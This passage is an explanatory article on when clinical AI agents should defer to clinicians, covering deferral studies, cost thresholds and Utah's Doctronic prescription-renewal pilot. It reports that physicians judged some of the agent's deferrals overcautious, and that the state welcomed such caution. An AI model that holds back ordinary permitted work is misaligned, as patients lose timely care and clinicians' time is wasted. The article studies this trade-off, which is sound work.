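CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the clinicians, with about 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the figures in the table work out to about 20% fewer (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%).

Deferral doesn't always help. In a study of five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis, no deferral strategy based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement for two of them. Such a strategy helps only if clinicians are right in cases the model gets wrong and the score can be used to identify those cases.

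Whether clinicians or models do better may also depend on the type of disease. In a liver study, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that divided the cases between them accordingly reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

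*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. Many earlier studies had simulated the human readers. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Classic learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also defer to a radiologist and show them the AI's answer. It deferred 38.2% of cases.

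The gain is surprisingly large, given that AI help alone raised radiologists' accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A version of the system that was given only the type of finding, such as an enlarged heart, also achieved 97.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right reader for each finding, which classic deferral should also be able to do to some extent. Sun and colleagues suspect that classic deferral overfitted the small dataset. They also had to pool several radiologists into one imaginary reader, so the system didn't learn when to rely on any particular radiologist.

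*MPD²-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma, decides whether to defer and then chooses among the available specialists. A developer who estimates h from a hospital's best specialist would set the threshold too high for a night when only a junior doctor is on duty.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective trial in Spain in which AI cleared low-risk mammograms alone and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Researchers compared this system with ordinary double reading for the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the system recalled 14.8% more women for further tests and failed the trial's noninferiority test for recalls. Whether the system is an improvement overall depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy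 woman.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

The agent may not know p precisely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't require an exact value. The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, which is 0.93 here. Suppose the test data included few patients similar to a given group, so the evidence is compatible with any value from 0.85 to 0.97. That range includes the threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to act. A range of 0.94 to 0.99 would still be wider than ideal, but it would justify acting because all of it is above the threshold.

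For the range that straddles the threshold, the costs at the two ends are:

| Choice | If p is 0.85 | If p is 0.97 | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Defer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pay 1 to find out which, then choose | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Acting on the average means treating p as 0.91, so the agent defers. The argument for this approach is that the expected loss from acting in a single decision depends only on the average value of p, not on the width of the range. The average also uses all the evidence. If 0.97 is four times as likely as 0.85, the average is 0.946 and the agent should act, at an expected loss of 5.4. However, the developer needs to know how likely each value is, and may have to guess.

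An agent that guards against the worst case picks the choice with the smaller maximum loss. That maximum is 15 for acting and 7 for deferring, so the agent defers even if p is four times as likely to be 0.97 as 0.85. This caution makes more sense for an agent that treats many people than for a single decision. If p is really 0.85 for a group of 100,000 patients, the agent makes 15,000 mistakes instead of 3,000, all with the same cause. A health service could reasonably accept some loss to avoid that risk.

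But a developer who assumes the worst case about the agent should also assume it about clinicians. If h could be between 0.02 and 0.15, the loss from deferring could be as high as 17, and acting becomes the more cautious choice. The worst-case approach also makes an agent defer often, because a low value of p is nearly always possible for an unusual patient.

Seeking information has the lowest average cost in the table, if the information exists. For an individual patient, a kidney test might resolve the uncertainty. If the problem is a shortage of similar patients in the test data, the developer can collect more cases. The agent could defer the next 300 such patients while recording what it would have done. About 255 of its proposed actions will be right if p is 0.85, compared with 291 if p is 0.97, so the results would almost certainly distinguish the two values. Deferral was already the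 best choice for these patients, so the study adds little work beyond checking the answers. If p is 0.97, the agent saves 4 units on every later patient.

A mammography system from 2025 uses both a probability and a rating of how certain that probability is. The AI decides alone only when it is certain enough, and radiologists read the other mammograms. In past data from more than 15,000 Dutch women, this reduced radiologists' workload by 38% with similar rates of recall and cancer detection, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). Verboom, one of the researchers, stresses in the ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* that having the uncertainty measure is more important than the team's particular way of dividing the work. In a press release from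 the radiology society RSNA, she said "We're not there yet" about sending some women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, though she could imagine doing so.

### Should some situations always trigger deferral?

A developer can also make the agent defer regardless of its confidence, for example when there are signs of abuse, when the patient may be unable to consent, or when an action is irreversible. Lin and colleagues describe a related method called capability gating, in which software withholds a whole class of irreversible operations from an agent instead of judging each one separately.

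Developers can't get the same effect by making L very large. If clinicians are wrong in 5% of cases, an agent with 97% confidence will act under the cost rule even if a mistake would be fatal. A fixed trigger therefore needs a justification other than the cost rule.

The developer can't verify the 97%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases where consent is doubtful, the developer would need about 300 such cases in a row without a mistake, and these cases are rare and hard to judge. Lin and colleagues suggest that a coarse but reliable restriction may limit the worst harm when detailed confidence estimates are inaccurate. They also describe robots that carry on despite uncertainty about their surroundings. A model may detect its uncertainty and still not use it to choose an action, so it is safer to enforce the restriction in separate software.

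Another justification for deferring is that p measures the wrong thing. An agent may be 99% confident that a sedative is the right drug for a patient whose partner answers all the questions. That confidence is about the drug, but the patient may need a private conversation. A clinician can arrange one, and may have legal duties that the agent can't fulfil.

Timing matters when an agent defers on an irreversible action. Suppose two prescriptions each have a 10% risk of being wrong, but one is a draft and the pharmacy has already dispensed the other. Deferral can prevent harm only for the draft. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal to decide whether to intervene based on how much it would help instead of how high the risk is. A simple way to do this is to place a trigger just before the irreversible step.

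The main objection is that triggers take up clinicians' time. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 consultations involve abuse, and that a trigger detects 80 of them but also goes off in 5% of the others. The trigger causes 575 deferrals, of which 86% are false alarms. At 2 units per deferral, the total is 1,150 units, or about 14 for each case of abuse detected. That seems a good use of clinicians' time if missing abuse is as bad as a wrong prescription. But ten triggers like this could overwhelm a small clinic, and the resulting wait would raise D for everyone.

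Triggers can also cause harm by delaying treatment. Nobody can undo an injection of adrenaline, but a patient with a severe allergic reaction may die while the agent waits for a clinician. A rule for such cases should let the agent recommend the injection and call for help at the same time. Some patients may also stop mentioning violence if they learn that a stranger will then read their answers. And a trigger works only if the agent recognises the situation, so an agent that misses the signs of abuse won't defer, however strict the rule is.

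Fixed triggers are easiest to defend when a clinician can do something the agent can't, the situation is recognisable, and a delay is safe. For an ordinary prescription renewal with a missing blood test, using the cost rule or asking a question is likely to work better.

### Who sets the costs?

The patient bears most of L, while clinicians, the clinic and other waiting patients bear much of D. A company that runs an agent may weigh the two differently. Suppose it pays 3 for each deferral but would bear only a fifth of the harm from a mistake, so its L is 20. Its threshold for acting is then 0.85 instead of 0.93. For a patient at p = 0.90, the company's expected loss is 2 if the agent acts and 3 if it defers, so the agent acts. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected loss is 10 if the agent acts and 7 if it defers, so deferring is better.

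Developers often choose a threshold without stating these costs. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of screening studies, describes one in which researchers chose a cut-off so that the AI would clear about half of the examinations alone. A workload target like this implies a value for D/L. Rearranging the rule gives

D/L = 1 − h − threshold

If clinicians are wrong in 5% of cases, a threshold of 0.90 implies that a wrong action is 20 times as bad as a deferral. Publishing that ratio would let patients and clinicians challenge it. The agreement for Doctronic's pilot in Utah doesn't specify its "safety thresholds", so readers can't work out the ratio and challenge it.

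Statistical conventions can hide the same judgement. One version of CoDoC deferred to a single reader and needed only 0.15 human readings per woman. It detected 64.4% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues used a noninferiority margin of 5 percentage points, so a loss of this size could pass their tests even though a screening programme might not accept it.

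Patients and clinicians could reasonably set L, while the health service estimates D and local data supply h and p. Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, where the images differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to be recalibrated.

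### How one threshold can burden some patients more

Patients with incomplete records may wait more often. Suppose an agent defers 10% of patients with full records and 40% of patients who recently moved to the country. If each group has 1,000 patients, 100 people in the first group and 400 in the second wait five days for a decision. The agent's lower confidence about the second group may be justified, and deferral protects these patients from mistakes, but the wait also means they run out of tablets more often. Requesting their old records or asking more questions could reduce the difference without making decisions less safe.

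An overconfident model can fail to defer when a patient needs it to. Tang and Chen cite 2026 research by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues on this problem. Letting a model abstain can harm patients with under-represented conditions when its calibration differs between conditions, even if the overall calibration error is small.

Clinicians may also be less accurate for some groups. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer those patients less often. Suppose clinicians are wrong for 20% of patients who don't speak their language, and the agent is wrong for 15%. The expected loss is 15 for acting and 22 for deferring, so under the rule, the agent should act. That reduces mistakes today, but it gives these patients less access to a clinician because clinicians currently serve them badly. If using an interpreter adds 3 units of loss but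 cuts the clinicians' error rate to 5%, the expected loss from deferring falls to 10 and deferring becomes the best choice.

The cost of deferral, D, also varies between patients. For a patient who would lose a day's pay to see a clinician, D might be 10, which lowers the threshold to 0.85. At p = 0.90, the agent would act for this patient and defer for a wealthier one. This suits each patient's circumstances, but poorer patients would then get a wrong action 10% of the time, compared with 5% for wealthier patients who see a clinician. An evening telephone appointment could avoid this trade-off by reducing D.

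Developers can include fairness in the training objective. Madras and colleagues add a penalty when the false-positive or false-negative rates of the whole system, including the human, differ between groups. They tested this with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and report that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate and less biased. However, the agent in the earlier example could make the same share of mistakes in both groups and still keep four times as many recent arrivals waiting, so evaluators also need to report deferral rates and waiting times for each group.

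## What happens when agents defer in practice?

The pilot in Utah has produced the first data from a clinical agent that renews prescriptions. Doctronic's agent started work in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and in May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Physicians reviewed every decision during that time. The agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests and deferred the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the deferrals. Out of every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

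| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65.5 |
| Renew | More information needed first | 6.5 |
| Defer | Deferral appropriate | 19.3 |
| Defer | Deferral overcautious | 8.7 |

The physicians would have held back about 26 of the 100 requests, and the agent deferred 19 of those, or 75%. It renewed 88% of the requests they considered ready. If we treat its two decisions as two levels of confidence, the AUROC is about 0.82, which is higher than most of the language models scored on medical questions. But these figures overstate the agent's performance, because the physicians were reviewing its recommendations instead of deciding independently.

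In the 6.5 cases where the agent would have renewed too soon, the physicians wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, but didn't necessarily want to refuse the drug. A better set of questions might therefore fix some of these cases without any change to the deferral threshold.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. If a looser threshold approved half of the requests the agent now defers out of overcaution and a tenth of those it defers appropriately, the agent would renew 78 prescriptions per 100 requests instead of 72, and physicians would object to 10.7% of those renewals instead of 9%. The state is in less of a hurry to reduce deferrals, and in its data sheet it describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new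 system.

### How 91% became 97%

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. That figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician approved, after a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information.

A second review of this kind can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician sees only the renewals that the first objected to. The first physician objected to 9% of renewals, and both objected to 3%. If the second physician had reviewed every renewal and been equally strict, they would also have objected to 9%, including 6% that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85%.

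So 97%, 91% and 85% could all describe the same agent. The gap between them reflects disagreement among physicians. On the disputed renewals, the second physician sided with the agent about two times in three. This is the pilot's most direct evidence on how reliably clinicians judge doubtful cases, and it isn't reassuring, although the second physician may have been lenient because they knew the case was disputed.

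The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. If the 91% agreement rate came from 180 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, allowing for chance alone. The state's AI office has since started an independent review.

### What happened to 2,317 requests

In October 2026, the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests that patients made between January and September. That is under 26%, which looks very different from the 72% in the data sheet.

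The summary doesn't define "completed". If it means that the agent recommended renewal, the two figures are consistent only if many requests never reached a decision. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the agent turns patients away if it can't confirm their identity or read the prescription, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. Others may give up. If 600 renewals were 72% of the requests that reached a decision, there were about 830 decisions, and nearly 1,500 requests ended earlier.

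"Completed" could also exclude cases where a physician had to step in, or the agent could have become more cautious after May. The explanation matters because better software could prevent a rejection caused by a blurred photograph, but a patient deferred for a missing kidney test needs the test. No one can calculate the true deferral rate unless the state publishes how many requests ended at each step.

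Two physicians both disagreed with the agent on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If those renewals were the ones the AI completed, the rate of these disagreements is at least 2.2%. With 13 cases in 600, the long-run rate could be from about 1.3% to 3.7%.

### Why agreement isn't a patient outcome

The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the agent and the physician may both approve lisinopril. The data sheet would count this as agreement even if the patient's kidneys got worse. Because the physician relies on the agent's questions, this is the same problem as when two agents share their errors.

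Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues raised this concern in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and they warned that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The agreement requires the agent to ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may remember having a blood test without knowing the result.

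Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. The agreement requires it to report any harm it "becomes aware" of, which depends on somebody telling the company. If 600 patients renew a prescription and complete follow-up finds no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.5%. If only one in five harmed patients would contact Doctronic, the absence of reports from those 600 is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%.

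About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the risk in cases where its agent and the physicians disagreed, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the agent misbehave found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. To measure them, it would need to compare patients' missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

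### The dispute over physician review

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, patients could stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The board had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

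The next day, the state refused to halt the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that the letter didn't give those professionals' overall conclusions.

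The state's argument is reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which applies most strongly once the agent renews prescriptions without prior review. The agreement allows Doctronic to name a physician as the prescriber even if that physician never deals with the patient, and protects the physician from certain disciplinary action. Such a physician couldn't catch the mistake if the agent failed to defer when it should have. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

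Other physicians' groups have at least partly sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks AI systems should meet common standards similar to those for licensing clinicians.

The state and the board have moved closer since April. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has set up a joint working group with the board. The state has also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

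### How people use an AI's confidence

Deferral protects patients only if the clinician who receives the case makes a good decision, and clinicians may not use the agent's confidence as its developer intended. In an experiment with 272 participants, Wang (2026) found that information about an AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but information about its performance on similar past cases did. A single accuracy figure is the same for easy and hard cases, so it doesn't help people decide when to overrule the AI.

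For the Utah agent, a reviewer might learn more from a note such as "physicians wanted more information in 30 of the last 200 renewals without a recent kidney test" than from a statement that the system is 91% accurate. The reviewer would also see which test is missing. But the rate is informative only if there are enough similar cases. If only ten exist and physicians objected to two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

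Wrong AI advice can also mislead trained people. In experiments from July 2026, wrong classifications by an AI swayed 223 people who said they were physicians. Because participants reported their own profession, the experiments are weaker evidence about practising clinicians than a study in a clinic would be. They still give a reason to doubt that human review automatically catches most errors.

Review may also become less careful as an agent improves. A Doctronic physician who approves 91 of every 100 renewals has a strong reason to expect the next one to be fine. Suppose physicians would object to 9% of renewals if they read them all carefully, but they read only two thirds carefully and approve the rest. They would then object to only 6%, and agreement would rise from 91% to 94% even though the agent hadn't changed. A developer could easily mistake that rise for an improvement in the agent.

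Developers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by mixing in test cases with known errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they miss about 20%, so a recorded error rate of 2% would suggest a true rate of about 2.5%. Reviewers could also record their own decision on a sample of cases before seeing the agent's.

### Too many deferrals

Alarm fatigue is clinicians' tendency to stop responding to alerts because so many are unnecessary. About seven in eight of the Michigan sepsis model's alerts were unnecessary. Physicians considered 69% of the Utah agent's deferrals appropriate, which is a much better rate.

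A tolerable deferral rate can still become a burden as volume grows. At 10,000 requests a month, the five-month figures imply 2,800 deferrals, of which about 870 would be needless. At five minutes each, the needless ones alone would take 72 hours of physician time a month. Physicians might respond by approving deferred renewals quickly, which would defeat the purpose of deferring them.

Suppose tired physicians approve 20% of the appropriate deferrals without a proper check. About four of every 100 requests would then get a renewal that a careful physician would have held back. That is more than half the 6.5 that the agent would have renewed too soon. Evaluators therefore need to measure the errors that remain after deferral, as well as whether the agent was right to defer.

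The agent can make deferred cases easier to judge by stating what information is missing. A physician can act on "no kidney test in the last 14 months" but would have to search the whole record if the agent wrote only "complex case." A developer can also sort deferrals by urgency, so that a patient with symptoms of an overdose doesn't wait behind ten cases of unreadable labels.

### Testing an agent without letting it act

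In a silent trial, an agent processes real cases while clinicians decide as usual without seeing its output. The evaluator later compares the two sets of decisions. The agent's recommendations can't influence the clinicians, so their agreement with the agent is more informative than it was in Utah. The developer can also check the agent's calibration on local patients before choosing a threshold.

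Doctronic's proposal to the state cited similar evidence from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But the company's founders were among the researchers, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

Silent trials can't fully test agents that hold conversations, because asking a patient about dizziness, for example, would affect the visit. The trial can only record the questions the agent would have asked. Silent trials also can't show how clinicians will respond to deferrals. They work best as the first stage of testing, before a stage in which the agent talks to patients and a clinician approves every action.

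Silent operation is useful again when the developer updates the model. The old version can keep making decisions while the new one processes the same requests in the background. This would partly address a concern that TechTarget attributes to Michelle Mello of Stanford, that vendors may change a system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

### How many cases to review

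Once an agent acts alone, somebody has to review a random sample of the cases it didn't defer. Reviewing only deferrals and complaints would miss the agent's confident mistakes. The sample size needed depends on how small a change in the error rate the evaluator wants to detect.

Suppose a health service accepts a 2% error rate but wants to know if the rate has reached 4%. A sample of 100 cases would contain, on average, two errors at 2% and four at 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the results of raising an alarm when the number of errors reaches a set limit, assuming the cases are independent and the reviewers make no mistakes.

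| Cases reviewed | Alarm at | False alarm if the true rate is 2% | Missed if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 errors | 14% | 43% |
| 250 | 8 errors | 13% | 21% |
| 600 | 18 errors | 6% | 8% |
| 800 | 23 errors | 6% | 4% |

So it takes roughly 600 to 800 reviewed cases to distinguish the two rates reliably. Comparing an old and a new version of an agent takes more, because both error rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the evaluator needs about 1,140 cases from each version. Distinguishing rarer error rates, such as 0.1% and 0.2%, takes almost 16,000 cases if the chance of mistaking either rate for the other is 5%.

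In the pilot's third phase, physicians are to review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At a rate of about 600 completed renewals in nine months, a 10% sample would provide only seven cases a month, and reviewing 600 cases would take more than seven years. At 10,000 renewals a month, it would take less than three weeks. A minimum number of reviews would therefore protect patients better than a percentage while the service is small.

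Reviewers can save effort by checking low-confidence cases more often, as long as they adjust the estimated error rate afterwards. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 renewals, 200 of them with low confidence. Reviewers check 100 of those and find eight errors, then check 40 of the other 800 and find one. Each error found in the first group represents two, and the error found in the second represents 20. The estimate is 8 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 36 errors, or 3.6%. Dividing nine errors by 140 reviews would give 6.4%, which is too high. But the estimate depends heavily on the one error found in the second group, so cutting that sample too far would make the estimate unreliable.

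### Recalibrating after release

The same reviews can show whether confidence still matches accuracy. Calibration can drift even if the model never changes, as it did with the kidney-injury models. If reviewers find that the agent was right on 180 of 200 renewals where it had 95% confidence, its true accuracy is probably between 85% and 93%, so it is overconfident. The developer can refit Platt scaling on the recent cases and apply the old threshold to the corrected confidence.

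If recalibration lowered the agent's confidence scores, more patients would fall below the threshold and the agent would defer more often. A company that is paid per completed renewal might then prefer to lower the threshold too, which would cancel the protection. The health service should decide on the threshold separately from recalibration, because moving the threshold changes how much risk patients face rather than correcting an estimate.

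A physician can judge a renewal within a day, but damage to a patient's kidneys might take months to appear. The evaluator could therefore use physicians' reviews for quick warnings and patient outcomes for slower corrections. A sudden rise in the deferral rate, or in the share of requests with missing information, can be an even earlier warning because the evaluator can detect it without knowing the right answers.

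### Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

Utah's pilots extend an agent's autonomy step by step. Nolla Health, the second company in the table, prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Its agent started in October 2026.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Later spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, in the agreement | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
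| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that the 250 cases apply to each group of medicines, which would explain why the first phase has lasted so long. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every case. This matters because physicians can distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one by reviewing 1,000 cases but not 100.

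A count of patients isn't enough to justify moving to the next stage. The state says that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", and the agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing. Suppose the state required 95% confidence that the error rate was below 4%. With 250 reviews, the agent could make at most four errors, and an agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 44% of the time. With 600 reviews, the limit would be 15 errors, and the same agent would pass about 85% of the time.

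The stages could also depend on the type of case. An agent might be allowed to renew allergy tablets on its own long before it can renew blood thinners, where a mistake could cause a serious bleed. Reviewing each group of medicines separately allows for this, but each group then needs its own sample. If a group's error rate rises, the agent should go back to the previous stage for that group. Utah's agreement lets the state cancel the pilot at any time, though suspending one group of medicines would often be enough.

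Later pilots have stricter conditions. HealthDay reports that two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, and that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) adds that the state's expanded programme will use third-party evaluators. Independent reviewers have less reason than a company's own physicians to classify a doubtful renewal as acceptable.

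### What Utah requires on uncertainty

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic's agent to defer when a case is complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be suffering complications from the drug. It doesn't require the agent to compute a probability, or the company to show that any probability it computes is calibrated.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of how many renewals the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The state can use these figures to calculate an overall error rate, as judged by physicians, but not to tell whether the agent was less confident in the renewals it got wrong.

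The agreement also requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and to label AI renewals for pharmacists, who can refer any renewal to a physician. But every AI renewal carries the same label, so a pharmacist can't tell one that the agent narrowly approved from one with no warning signs.

The state could close much of this gap with a small change to the monthly report. If Doctronic recorded a confidence score for every request, including deferred ones, before the physician's review, the state could draw a reliability diagram and calculate an AUROC from decisions that physicians are already making. It could also see how many patients would wait and how many mistakes would get through at any other threshold.
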